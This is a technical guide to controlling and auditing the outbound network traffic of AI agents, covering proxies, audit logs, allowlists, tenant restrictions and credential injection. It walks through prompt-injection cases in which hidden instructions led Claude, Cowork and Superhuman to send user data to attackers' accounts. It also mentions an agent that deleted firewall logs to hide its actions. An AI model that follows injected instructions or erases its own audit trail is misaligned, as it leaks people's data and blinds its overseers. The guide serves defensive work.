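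A better approach is to turn exemptions into rules. Aviatrix's *VCA for Azure AI Foundry Agents Technical Brief* describes a firewall policy that explicitly permits the Microsoft services hosted agents need at runtime, and every rule writes to a log. Some rules cover groups of Microsoft addresses that update automatically. This prevents outages when addresses change, but the groups cover entire services, probably including parts that other customers use. The rules also forbid decryption, so the firewall can't inspect what the agents send there.

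The company could go further by giving platform components their own identities. For example, the node could download images as `image-puller`, an identity that may reach only the company's registry. The same policy would then cover both platform and agent traffic, and the remaining exemptions should fit on a list short enough for someone to review.

### Tests for missing identity

Testing only with valid credentials will not reveal a permissive fallback. An operator should cause each failure deliberately and send the test requests to a server that the company controls.

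| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Use a valid identity and a permitted destination | Success |
| Repeat with no credential | Refusal |
| Repeat with an expired certificate, then one from an unknown authority | Refusal |
| Use a valid identity with no rules | Refusal at every destination |
| Omit the user from a delegated request | Refusal |
| Start a pod without an identity label | No outbound connections or outside DNS lookups |
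| Send requests continuously while a new run starts | Refusals until its identity works, then access only to its own list |
| Stop the policy service | Cached permissions work until they expire, and new destinations fail |
| Stop the proxy and try to connect directly | Failure |

The tests with missing or invalid credentials must use a destination that a valid agent can reach. Otherwise the allowlist may refuse the request and hide the fact that the proxy never checked the credential. agentgateway's own test requests pypi.org, a permitted host, without credentials and expects a 407 error. It then repeats the request with credentials and expects success, which shows that the first refusal wasn't a network fault.

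A script that checks only the HTTP status reported by the command-line tool curl can't distinguish a missing credential from a forbidden host. When a proxy refuses a connection, curl reports the status as 000 and exits with code 56, and the real 407 or 404 appears only in its verbose output. A timeout is even less informative, since packets dropped by Cilium look the same to the client as a broken connection. Checking the test server for incoming requests gives better evidence that nothing got through, and if the company also runs the DNS server for that domain, it can check for stray lookups there.

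Agent Sandbox's test script covers only its two labelled sandboxes, so an operator who reuses it should add an unlabelled sandbox. A Hermes operator should stop the proxy and confirm that no new sandbox starts. Both tests are worth repeating after an upgrade or a migration, when someone may have changed a default or left a temporary fallback switched on.

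## What should be recorded about each decision?

After the proxy allows or refuses a request, its last step is to store an audit record of that decision. Months later, the record should let an investigator work out which agent contacted which system, for whom and under which rule.

| Field | Content | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the proxy decided, in UTC | Putting events from several logs in order |
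| Agent identity | The verified agent type | Finding the agent and its allowlist |
| Run or task | An identifier that the company never reuses | Separating forty copies of one agent |
| User | A name, "none" or "unknown" | Finding whose authority the agent used |
| Identity evidence | The method and the credential's serial number | Judging how far to trust the name |
| Destination | The normalised hostname, the port and the address used | Establishing where data went |
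| Method and path | Both, if the proxy can read them | Telling a read from a deletion |
| Decision | Allow, deny or, in observe-only mode, "would deny" | Separating attempts from completed requests |
| Matching rule | The rule's name, or the reason none applied | Finding a rule that is too broad or too narrow |
| Policy version | A version number or hash of the rules | Recovering the rules in force at the time |
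| Bytes sent | The total when the connection closes | Estimating how much data could have left |

In the user field, "none" means no person requested the work, and "unknown" means the proxy couldn't determine whether anyone did. The record should include the policy version beside the rule's name, since someone may have edited the rule after the decision.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a similar list from compliance guidance. It adds the classification of the data accessed, which an egress proxy usually can't determine. The guidance also favours recording each event as it happens over reconstructing the record when the task ends, so an agent that crashes halfway still leaves a usable log.

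A missing detail can make a record nearly useless. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard whose minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. An egress log with the same gap would record the invoice agent's request but not its destination.

### Two records for the invoice agent

Suppose run 5210 of the invoice agent, a nightly job, reads a statement from the finance API. The proxy decrypts this traffic, so it can record the method and path:

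```
{
  "id": "d-88213",
  "time": "2026-10-06T01:12:08.417Z",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "run": "run-5210",
  "user": "none",
  "identified_by": "client certificate, serial 7c41",
  "destination": "finance.example.com:443",
  "address": "10.20.4.7",
  "method": "GET",
  "path": "/v1/statements/september",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "invoice-read-statements",
  "policy_version": "2026-10-02.3"
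}
{ "id": "d-88213", "event": "closed", "bytes_sent": 640 }
```

The proxy records the byte count in a second entry because the count isn't final until the exchange ends, and the proxy shouldn't edit a stored record. A shared identifier links the two entries.

Twenty-three seconds later, the same run asks for github.com:

```
{
  "id": "d-88240",
  "time": "2026-10-06T01:12:31.902Z",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
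  "run": "run-5210",
  "user": "none",
  "identified_by": "client certificate, serial 7c41",
  "destination": "github.com:443",
  "address": null,
  "method": "CONNECT",
  "path": null,
  "decision": "deny",
  "rule": "no rule matched",
  "policy_version": "2026-10-02.3",
  "bytes_sent": 0
}
```

There is no address because the proxy refused before looking up the name.

A denial shows that a program tried something, but not why. An invoice might contain injected instructions, a software library might be checking for updates, or the agent might have a legitimate new need for a destination that nobody added to its list. Other records help distinguish these explanations. If every run has requested github.com since Tuesday's software update, the library is the likely cause. If only run 5210 has requested it, and did so just after opening one vendor's invoice, injection is more likely.

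Investigating misuse of a permitted destination requires records of allowed requests. If an injected instruction makes the agent send financial records to the vendor API, which is on its allowlist, the proxy won't deny anything. From the allow records, the company can see that run 5210 read 40 monthly statements instead of one, then sent the vendor 2.1 MB instead of the usual 20 kB. It can't tell what the 2.1 MB contained, but it knows which statements to treat as exposed. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs an AI* (2026) describes how OpenShell logs each denied connection with its destination, port, program file and reason. Denial records like these wouldn't be enough on their own to reconstruct the theft.

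When the proxy denies a request that it can't attribute to an agent, it should record the source address and the reason for the refusal, and enter the agent's name as "unattributed" instead of guessing it from the address. These records reveal gaps in coverage. If one machine produces thirty such denials in an hour, all for a missing certificate, the system that launches agents there has probably stopped delivering certificates. A single denial from a machine that should run no agents may come from a program that nobody registered. The records don't cover programs that bypass the proxy, whose requests never reach it.

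### Smokescreen's decision line

Fly.io's example of Stripe's proxy, Smokescreen, includes a decision line from January 2021. It has counterparts for most of the recommended fields.

| Recommended field | Smokescreen's field | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | `start_time` | 2021-01-13 11:35:13 UTC |
| Agent identity | `role` | `authed` |
| Run or task | `trace_id` could hold it | empty |
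| User | none | |
| Identity evidence | `src_host_common_name` | `unknown` |
| Destination | `requested_host`, `dst_ip` | `fly.io:443` and an IPv6 address |
| Method | `proxy_type` | `connect` |
| Decision | `allow` | `true` |
| Matching rule | `decision_reason` | "rule has allow and report policy" |
| Policy version | none | |
| Bytes sent | `bytes_out`, on a separate closing line | `0xc000137318` |

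Another field, `enforce_would_deny`, is true. The role was in observe-only mode, so Smokescreen allowed a connection that it would have refused under enforcement.

The byte count, if read as hexadecimal, would mean about 825 GB in 0.17 seconds, so it is almost certainly a memory address that the program printed by mistake. Operators should check the values in a log as well as the field names, for example by sending a file of known size through the proxy.

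pkg.go.dev lists the field names for a later version of Smokescreen, and there is still none for the policy version. An operator could log a hash of the rule file whenever Smokescreen loads it, then use the time of each decision to find the rules that applied.

### Counters for alerts, events for investigations

Hubble, Cilium's monitoring component, can count denied connections and can also log individual ones. In its two-sandbox demonstration, Agent Sandbox sets up counters such as this one (the count of 7 is invented):

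```
hubble_drop_total{source="sandbox-demo/sandbox-team-b",
  destination="github.com", reason="POLICY_DENIED"} 7
```

The counter's labels name the sandbox and the destination it tried to reach. A monitoring system reads the counter at intervals and can raise an alert when the count rises. But the counter doesn't record when each attempt happened, which run made it or which policy version applied. Adding run identifiers as labels would create a new counter for every run, which would soon consume a lot of resources.

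Hubble's drop counter is off by default. Cilium's *Monitoring & Metrics* explains that the counter's standard labels are only the reason and the protocol, so an operator has to add the source and destination. The destination label can contain every DNS name known for an address, separated by commas, so it may not identify which site the agent tried to reach. Hubble also removes a pod's counters one minute after the pod is deleted, so a monitoring system that reads them less than once a minute may miss the last denials from a short-lived sandbox.

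For investigations, Hubble can write each event to a file with its time, source, destination, ports and verdict. This is also off by default. Cilium's *Configuring Hubble exporter* gives an example filter that keeps only dropped connections and errors, which saves space but leaves no record of allowed connections. The default settings keep the current 10 MB file and five older ones. At 500 bytes an event, roughly the size of Cilium's sample, these files hold 120,000 events. A machine producing 100 events a second would start overwriting its oldest records after 20 minutes, so the company has to copy them elsewhere promptly.

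Nobody can read all these events as they arrive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that one agent may produce dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of harmless agents are running. It proposes using fixed rules, which take little compute, to choose which actions a language model should review. One rule looks for egress after sensitive data has entered an agent's context. An egress log records only the egress, so the rule also needs records from the agent's own software.

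### How a log loses the agent

When agents share a credential, as the `authed` clients do in the Fly.io example, the source address may be the only way to tell them apart in the log. Addresses in container systems may last just a few seconds, according to Cilium, so an investigator would need a history of which pod held each address and when.

Reused names cause a similar problem. If the company deletes `sandbox-team-b` and creates another sandbox with the same name, Hubble's labels look identical for both. Run identifiers should therefore stay unique for at least as long as the company keeps its logs.

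Network address translation sends many agents' connections from one shared address, so outside services can't identify an agent by its address. GitHub's log would show the shared address and a source port. To find the agent, the company would need to match the port and time against its own records. Smokescreen's later field list includes the local address of the outgoing connection, which helps with this matching. If another device translates the address again, the company needs that device's records too.

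Some log labels describe only the proxy. In Google Cloud's *view proxy transaction logs*, the labels on each entry include the gateway's name, region and network, so an investigator has to look for the client in the rest of the entry. If requests pass through several proxies, each proxy should record the same request identifier so that the company can follow a request across the logs.

### Protecting the log

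An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, as the patching agent did by deleting the firewall logs. The proxy should send records to storage outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't change or delete them. The people whose decisions the log documents shouldn't have write access either. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers these precautions under protection of audit information (AU-9) and separation of duties (AC-5).

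A hash chain makes later changes easier to detect, because each record's hash also covers the hash before it. For record rᵢ at position i,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the values together. If someone edits record 550, its hash no longer matches and the chain breaks there. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorisation service that runs on a separate machine from the agent, uses this construction for every authentication result and tool decision.

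Someone with full control of the log could edit record 550 and recalculate every hash from that point on. The chain would then look valid, so another team needs to keep a copy of a recent hash. If that team had saved the hash of record 600, it would no longer match the log, which would reveal the edit. The saved hash wouldn't reveal an edit to record 800 or the deletion of everything after record 600. Saving hashes more often reduces the number of recent records that someone could change or delete without being detected.

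*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that hashes can help show that a record existed and hasn't been altered, but do not by themselves prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the content is accurate. For example, if Smokescreen hashed its faulty byte count, the chain would be intact but the count would still be wrong.

A hash chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting copy in tests on synthetic workloads. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals, and it doesn't claim that entries written after an attacker takes over the host are true. It treats hash chains with write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits, and recommends adding a public blockchain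 only when disputing organisations haven't agreed on a neutral party to trust.

To look for records missing from the proxy's log, a company needs a second log written by a different system, such as a firewall that all outbound traffic must cross. If a connection appears only in the firewall's log, a program may have bypassed the proxy. If it appears only in the proxy's log, the connection may have failed, the firewall may have lost data, or someone may have invented the record. Zhao recommends comparing such records in both directions, and uses an invented case to show why separate systems should write them. In this case, an agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was delivered, but the authorization server's log, if complete, proves that nobody granted the required permission.

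Traffic that avoids both logs goes unrecorded, and records can also be lost without an attacker. Hubble counts the events it loses, for example when a buffer fills. If that count rises, a missing record from the same period is weak evidence that there was no traffic.

### Tracing a request back to its cause

An egress log can show that run 5210 sent 2.1 MB to the vendor, but not which invoice contained the instruction. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness, the code that runs between calls to the language model, keep additional records. They identify eight kinds of transfer, including reading a tool's output, shortening the conversation, saving a memory, taking an action and delegating to a subagent. At each transfer, the harness writes a hash-chained record of the sources, permissions and checks involved. An investigator could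 follow the links from the vendor request back to the invoice, even if the instruction had been stored in the agent's memory for a week.

Shah and Kathrotia built the system in Python and tested it on 240 multi-step runs, 120 harmless and 120 with deliberate faults. The full records detected 98.3% of the faulty runs and identified the exact step at fault in the same percentage, with no false alarms. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7%, also with no false alarms. Without the links between pieces of content, the system identified the right step in only 48.3% of cases. Recording typically added a delay of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer.

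This is good evidence that the records capture faults they were designed to capture. The six types of fault closely match the failures that motivated the design, so real incidents would probably be harder to trace. Shah and Kathrotia say that live production systems need broader testing. They also exclude a compromised harness from their threat model and leave unlogged side channels as an open problem. An egress log partly fills that gap, because the enforcement point can record a connection that the harness missed. If both logs included the same run identifier, an investigator could combine them.

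### Volume, retention and private URLs

Full records take up little space for a small company. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event. At that size, 100,000 decisions would take up about 51 MB a day, or 19 GB a year, so the invented company could keep records of every allowed request as well as every denied one. Large operators would need far more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, each with a thousand records, would produce about half a terabyte daily, not counting any stored content.

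The company should keep records for longer than an incident might go unnoticed. Some operators will also have legal duties. Zhao notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The requirement doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim about an agent.

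More detailed records also contain more private data to protect. A URL may contain a customer's name, a search term or an access key. Cilium's *Layer 7 Protocol Visibility* warns that Hubble doesn't redact such information by default when it records web requests. Operators can turn on redaction for query strings, login details and selected headers. A secret in the path, as in some password-reset links, would need separate treatment.

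*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of an action's parameters and outputs instead of the raw content. But if the hidden value is a six-digit invoice number, anyone with the hash can hash all million possibilities and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, which prevent this guessing by anyone without the key. They also suggest keeping any full text that investigators need in a separate store with restricted access.

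Encryption can limit access further. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can decrypt only those three. *aiAuthZ* removes old content without breaking the hash chain by erasing the encrypted details but keeping each record's decision and the hashes. The company could delete full URLs after 90 days and still show that the invoice agent contacted the finance API.

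Hostnames and paths can also contain text chosen by an agent or an attacker controlling it. Log viewers should display that text without interpreting it as code. An agent that reads the log should treat that text as untrusted, because a denied request could contain an instruction meant for that reader.

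## What can a compromised agent still do through permitted destinations?

An agent under an attacker's control may never trigger a denial, because it can send data through permitted destinations. A hostname rule restricts where data goes, but not whose account receives it. The coding agent needs github.com for the company's private repositories, but anyone else can open an account there too. Model APIs and storage services also serve all their customers at shared addresses. With a mail service, the agent can send data to an outsider from the company's own mailbox, so the attacker doesn't need an account with that service.

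Requests to a permitted host can vary in the account they use, the action they perform and the amount of data they carry. Each available remedy restricts only some of these.

### Leaks through an approved API

Researchers demonstrated this problem twice with Anthropic products. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported a leak from the sandbox where Claude runs code. The sandbox's default network setting was labelled as allowing only package managers, but it also allowed api.anthropic.com. Hidden instructions in a document led Claude to upload a user's data to the researcher's Anthropic account, up to 30 MB at a time. Anthropic closed the report after an hour as out of scope, then confirmed five days later that such leaks were in scope.

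In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork had the same weakness. Hidden instructions in a document led it to upload a confidential file to an outsider's account, with no human approval required at any step. Both cases were demonstrations that the leak was possible, and neither showed that anyone had used it to steal data.

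Anthropic describes the cause in *How we contain Claude across products*. Cowork can't function without api.anthropic.com, and its egress proxy checked only the destination. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function available there, including, in this case, uploading files to any customer's account.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that session. It put the proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The check therefore works only if the agent doesn't gain control of the virtual machine. For cloud sessions, Anthropic describes a mandatory proxy outside the sandbox, which is a safer place for it.

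Other services can receive stolen data too. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the email assistant Superhuman sent content from dozens of messages to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's rules permitted docs.google.com, where anyone can create a form. In another case, the default allowlist for the browser tool in Antigravity, Google's coding product, included a site that lets anyone record incoming requests.

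### Rules on methods and paths

If the proxy decrypts traffic to github.com, the company can limit the coding agent to paths under `/example/`, the company's GitHub organisation. The agent then can't push code to a stranger's repository. fnox's *Credential proxy* documents a similar rule that lets an agent use a GitHub API token only for GET, POST and PATCH requests to one organisation's repositories.

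Rules on methods alone are less useful. Git uses POST both to copy a repository and to push to one, so a rule that permits only GET prevents the agent from copying code. The two operations use different paths, so a path rule can separate them. A GET request can also leak data, because it can carry data in its query string, as Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, points out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. The Google Form in the Superhuman leak stored data that arrived this way.

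A path rule can restrict the account only if the path identifies the account. GitHub puts the owner's name in a repository's path, but a model API typically identifies the customer by the API key. A rule that permitted model calls and refused file uploads would have blocked both leaks from Claude as the researchers demonstrated them, but it would still have let the agent make model calls with another customer's key. Some APIs use one path for every request. GitHub's GraphQL API, for example, takes the repository name in the request body, so the proxy has to interpret the body or block that path.

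Some services use different hostnames for reading and writing. The coding agent downloads packages from pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, while publishers upload them to upload.pypi.org. The agent's allowlist uses exact hostnames and omits upload.pypi.org, so the agent can't publish a package, but a `*.pypi.org` entry would allow it to.

### Tenant restrictions

Under a tenant restriction, the proxy adds a header listing the customer accounts, or tenants, that the company approves. The service then refuses requests that use any other account. GitHub announced general availability of its version in *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025). For the coding agent, it would work as follows:

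1. The agent sends a request to github.com, and the proxy decrypts it.
2. The proxy adds the header `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise` with the company's enterprise ID.
3. GitHub checks whether the account or token in the request belongs to that enterprise.
4. If it belongs to someone else, GitHub returns a 403 error and logs the refusal.

The log entry doesn't name the account, so the company has to identify the agent from its own proxy records.

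According to GitHub, the restriction is off by default and available only to enterprises that manage their users' accounts centrally. It doesn't cover SSH, another way to connect to GitHub, so the company has to block port 22 and ssh.github.com separately. Anonymous users can still read public repositories, so the coding agent can copy a stranger's code along with any instructions hidden in it.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a similar header that covers API keys and OAuth tokens as well as web logins. The header should stop uploads like those in the two leaks, provided the sandbox's traffic passes through the company's proxy. The proxy must overwrite the header on every request, because if it only added the header when missing, a hijacked agent could send its own list of approved accounts.

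This remedy works only if the service supports it. Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists headers for ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* also covers Microsoft 365. Many smaller services probably have no equivalent. For example, the invoice agent's vendor API may offer only a hostname and a key.

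A tenant restriction also checks which account is in use, not who can see the data. If the company's approved account is allowed to post publicly, the coding agent can publish private code under the company's name. The restriction also wouldn't stop the support agent from emailing customer records to an outsider.

### Credential injection

Credential injection keeps secrets at the proxy, so an attacker who takes over the coding agent can't copy its GitHub token and use it later from another machine.

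Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes one implementation, called outbound Workers. These are small programs that intercept requests leaving a sandbox on Cloudflare's platform. If the company ran its coding agent there, a request could proceed as follows:

1. The agent sends a request to github.com without a key.
2. A proxy on the same machine decrypts the request, using a certificate authority created for that sandbox alone.
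3. Cloudflare runs the program that the company wrote for github.com.
4. The program looks up the key for that sandbox's ID.
5. It adds the key to a header and forwards the request to GitHub.

The platform supplies the sandbox's ID, so the agent can't request another sandbox's key by giving a false ID. The company can also change the rules while the sandbox is running. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a sandbox can reach github.com and npmjs.org, a JavaScript package registry, while it installs software, and then the operator blocks all HTTP requests. The company could similarly block the coding agent's access to pypi.org once its packages are installed.

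iron-proxy, the open-source proxy that Hermes uses, instead gives the agent a placeholder for each key. According to Nous Research, a request from a Hermes sandbox goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software puts the placeholder where it would normally put its key.
2. iron-proxy checks the destination against the allowlist and refuses a host that isn't on it.
3. It decrypts the request and looks for the placeholder.
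4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. It encrypts the request again and forwards it.

Existing software can use the placeholder without modification, and a thief can't use it without access to the proxy. But Hermes creates one placeholder per provider, apparently shared by all its sandboxes, so the placeholder doesn't identify the agent. ZenML's *Credential proxy* instead gives each run its own proxy token, which the destination wouldn't accept.

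The proxy also has to restrict where in a request it will insert a secret. If it replaced placeholders anywhere, a hijacked agent could put one in a public comment and the proxy would publish the real key. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* avoids this by requiring the operator to name the exact field if a secret belongs in the body. fnox's GitHub example permits the token only in the Authorization header.

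### iron-proxy's token exchange

Some services accept short-lived OAuth tokens in place of fixed keys, and iron-proxy can obtain these itself. It reads a longer-lived credential, such as a client secret, from the company's secret store and exchanges it for an access token at the service's token endpoint. It caches the access token, adds it to requests for the configured hosts and gets a new one when needed. It also answers token requests from software in the sandbox, so client libraries can complete their usual login without the real credential.

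The exchange limits the damage if an access token leaks, for example because a destination repeats it in a response. It doesn't shorten the time a hijacked agent can use the service, since iron-proxy will keep obtaining tokens as long as the agent's requests match the rules. None of iron-proxy's three methods of obtaining a token is the OAuth exchange that can name both Dana and the coding agent, so a company that wants GitHub or another destination to check Dana's permissions has to get her identity there another way.

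An operator should also check how broadly the proxy applies each token. In one of iron-proxy's Google Cloud examples, the key file stays at the proxy, but the proxy applies the token to every host under googleapis.com. With a pattern that broad, the protection has to come mostly from the permissions Google attaches to the credential.

### When the agent brings its own key

Credential injection protects the company's keys, but a hijacked agent can still use a key that an attacker supplies, as in the two leaks from Claude. To prevent this, the proxy has to remove any credential the agent supplies, from every place the service accepts one, before it adds the company's own. In Nous Research's list of supported formats, an Anthropic key can be in either of two headers, and a Google Gemini key can be in a header or the URL.

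If the proxy removes every other credential, credential injection works much like a tenant restriction, even for a service that doesn't offer one. A product may not remove those credentials by default. Nous Research lists data theft through allowed hosts among the threats that its proxy doesn't prevent. An operator can test this by sending a request with a valid key from a second account that the company owns and confirming that the proxy blocks the request or replaces the key.

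### The objection that the proxy becomes a confused deputy

Thakker warns that a proxy is a confused deputy, like the compiler Hardy described, if it attaches credentials to any request the agent makes. An attacker who controls the agent can then use a key without stealing it.

At the invented company, all of the eight destinations except the two Python package hosts need a credential. If one proxy holds all six credentials and can't tell the agents apart, every agent can use every credential, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 agent–credential pairs. Only 8 of those pairs are needed, since the invoice agent needs three credentials, the coding agent two and the support agent three. Without separate identities, the invoice agent could read private code on github.com despite never holding the GitHub token.

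The proxy can prevent this by identifying the agent, checking the destination and any method or path against that agent's rules, and only then adding the secret. Each secret should also work only for named hosts, as Permit describes in *Security*, so that the proxy never sends the GitHub token to another site. Thakker similarly recommends per-agent identity, least privilege and a destination allowlist.

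These safeguards answer the objection for the 10 surplus pairs, but for the remaining 8, the proxy will still act for a hijacked agent. If injected instructions tell the coding agent to delete a branch in a permitted repository, the request passes every check and the proxy adds the token.

### Limits on volume

A proxy can limit how many requests an agent makes to each destination, or how much data it sends there. Request limits do little to prevent data theft. Permit's default of 600 requests a minute to one host would allow 600 uploads of 30 MB each, or 18 GB a minute.

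Byte limits slow bulk theft but do little against small thefts. If an agent may send at most L bytes a day to a destination, an attacker needs at least S/L days to send S bytes there. With a limit of 5 MB a day on uploads to github.com, copying a 200 MB repository would take at least 40 days. But a customer list with 10,000 rows of 100 bytes each is only 1 MB, so it could be sent in a day, and an access key fits in one short request.

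The coding agent sends large amounts of private code to the model endpoint every day, so any limit there would have to be high enough to allow normal work. An attacker who could use that endpoint under another account could hide a lot of stolen code in traffic of the usual size.

Patient attackers can stay below almost any volume limit. Thakker suggests that companies rehearse an incident in which a hijacked support agent includes a few records from other customers in each reply to the attacker over a week. The replies look like the agent's ordinary work, so someone has to check their content to detect the leak. Volume limits are most useful as alarms for sudden changes, while tenant restrictions or path rules do more to prevent leaks.

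### Separating private data from open platforms

The company could also split the coding agent's work between two agents. One would work on private code, with access only to the company's GitHub account, an internal copy of approved packages and the model endpoint. The other would contribute to public projects. It could read strangers' issues and post on open platforms, but it would have no private code to leak. Thakker applies the same reasoning to a research agent, which he would give fairly broad web access if it can't see anything internal.

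GitHub suggests a similar division for people. A "work" network adds the tenant header, while users who need personal accounts to contribute to public projects use an "open source" network that doesn't. If the proxy authenticates its users, it can instead omit the header for selected people. With per-agent identity, the company could likewise omit the header for the public agent and keep it for the private one.

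The two agents will sometimes need to share information, and the public agent's reports can carry injected instructions, just as the package installer's reports could. Anthropic notes that a subagent can reduce this risk by returning structured facts instead of raw text. For example, the public agent could return a package name and version number in fixed fields. Anthropic also warns that trusting a subagent's output more than other tool output creates a new route for injection.

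Information should rarely flow from the private agent to the public one. An error message from the private agent might include source code or a customer's name, and the public agent could post it. A person could check these messages if there are only a few.

After this division, the private agent still reads tickets and third-party packages, and it sends code to an outside model provider. Separating the agents therefore reduces the number of ways data can leave, but doesn't remove the need to control which accounts the private agent can use.

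### What a hijacked coding agent could still do

The following table considers each remedy on its own, added to the coding agent's existing hostname allowlist.

| Added remedy | Sending private code to a stranger's account | Copying a key for later use | Damaging the company's repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Method and path rules | Blocked on GitHub if the path names the owner, but possible at the model endpoint | Possible | Possible within the permitted paths and methods |
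| Tenant restriction | Blocked at services that support it | Possible | Possible |
| Credential injection | Possible unless the proxy removes other credentials | Blocked for keys that only the proxy holds | Possible |
| Volume limit | Possible in small amounts | Possible | Possible |
| Separate agents | Harder, because the agent on open platforms has no private code | Possible for each agent's own keys | Possible for the agent with write access |

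For this agent, the best combination is probably a tenant restriction, path rules and credential injection. Together they cover most of the first two columns and require only one decrypting proxy. No remedy in the table prevents damage to the company's own repositories, because the agent needs permission to change them.

### Controls at the destination and human approval

An egress proxy can't distinguish a useful code change from sabotage when both go to a permitted repository through a permitted account. Permitted but harmful actions need controls at the destination or human approval.

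GitHub can require someone to review a change before it enters a protected branch. Thakker would let a coding agent commit to its own branch and open a pull request, but not merge it or push to a protected branch. He would also let the agent propose infrastructure changes, which would go through the same review as a person's changes. He recommends enforcing branch protection in the version control system so that it still works if the agent bypasses its own policy.

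Narrow permissions at the destination help too. If the support agent's account can read customer records but not delete them, injected instructions can't make it delete any. A spending limit at a cloud provider can limit financial losses. Thakker recalls an incident in which agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. He doesn't name the company, so the figure is hard to verify, but a hostname allowlist that included the provider would have permitted every purchase.

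Human approval works poorly when agents ask for it constantly. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Still, these findings are a good reason to reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse or that send information outside the company.

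Thakker would require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or does anything consequential. Applied strictly, this rule would cover nearly everything the coding agent does, because its tickets and packages can contain text from outsiders. The company could reasonably let the agent push to its own branch in a private repository without approval. Merging that branch, posting publicly or changing who can read the repository would need a person's approval, and GitHub should block these actions until someone approves them.

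## How are allowlists written, tested and kept up to date?

An enforcement point applies its allowlist as written, so an error in the list affects every decision. For an agent with a narrow job, a good list is fairly easy to write. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes taking one from first draft to enforcement on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and hosting agents. The egress controls are in preview, and Microsoft doesn't intend them for production use. The example is an invoice agent that needs a finance API and a vendor API, much like the one at the invented company.

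### From first draft to enforcement

The walkthrough amounts to five steps:

1. List the exact hostname of each API the agent needs. Exact names let a reviewer see the boundary without working out what a wildcard covers.
2. Set the default action to deny.
3. Set the network mode to Audit. This is Foundry's observe-only mode, which evaluates and logs the policy without blocking anything.
4. Attach the policy to the agent in a test project and watch its calls.
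5. Change the mode to Enforced, then make one permitted call and one forbidden call.

With the invented company's hostnames, the egress section of the policy would look like this at step 3:

```
"egressPolicy": {
  "mode": "Audit",
  "defaultAction": "Deny",
  "rules": [
    { "name": "finance", "ruleType": "Fqdn",
      "match": { "host": "finance.example.com" },
      "action": { "actionType": "Allow" } },
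    { "name": "vendor", "ruleType": "Fqdn",
      "match": { "host": "vendor.example.net" },
      "action": { "actionType": "Allow" } }
  ]
}
```

The file in the walkthrough also has a `mode` setting outside this section, set to `Blocking`. That setting apparently controls the content filters in the same policy, so a reviewer who sees it could wrongly conclude that the network rules are in force.

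The forbidden call should go to a server the company runs, and it's worth making both calls in both modes.

| Test call | Under Audit | Under Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Finance API (permitted) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Company's test server (forbidden) | Succeeds, and the log marks it as a would-be denial | Fails |

If the forbidden call fails under Audit too, the server may simply be down, and its failure under Enforced proves nothing.

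Operators can also make mistakes when attaching the policy. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* explains how to attach content filters, which belong to the same kind of policy. The agent's definition must contain the policy's full resource ID. If the definition omits the whole setting that holds this ID, the agent runs without a guardrail. If it includes the setting but no policy name, the agent gets a Microsoft default. Either omission would presumably leave out the invoice agent's network rules as well, and the agent would keep working. An operator can catch the mistake by checking the ID in the deployed version. Even when the policy is attached correctly, Foundry separately allows the connections its own platform needs.

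Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to sandboxes on its Azure cloud, also advises starting with a default deny and the smallest workable list. But its example permits `*.github.com`, which includes gist.github.com, where anyone with an account can publish text. The guide also tells operators to wait a few seconds after saving before they test, since a test that runs too soon might check the old rules.

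### The risk in observe-only mode

Observe-only mode helps an operator find destinations missing from the allowlist before the gaps interrupt work. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends building the allowlist from traffic observed in this mode rather than from guesses. But the mode offers no protection while it runs. If the invoice agent reads a malicious invoice during the trial and uploads its records, the upload will be logged as one the policy would have denied, but it won't be blocked.

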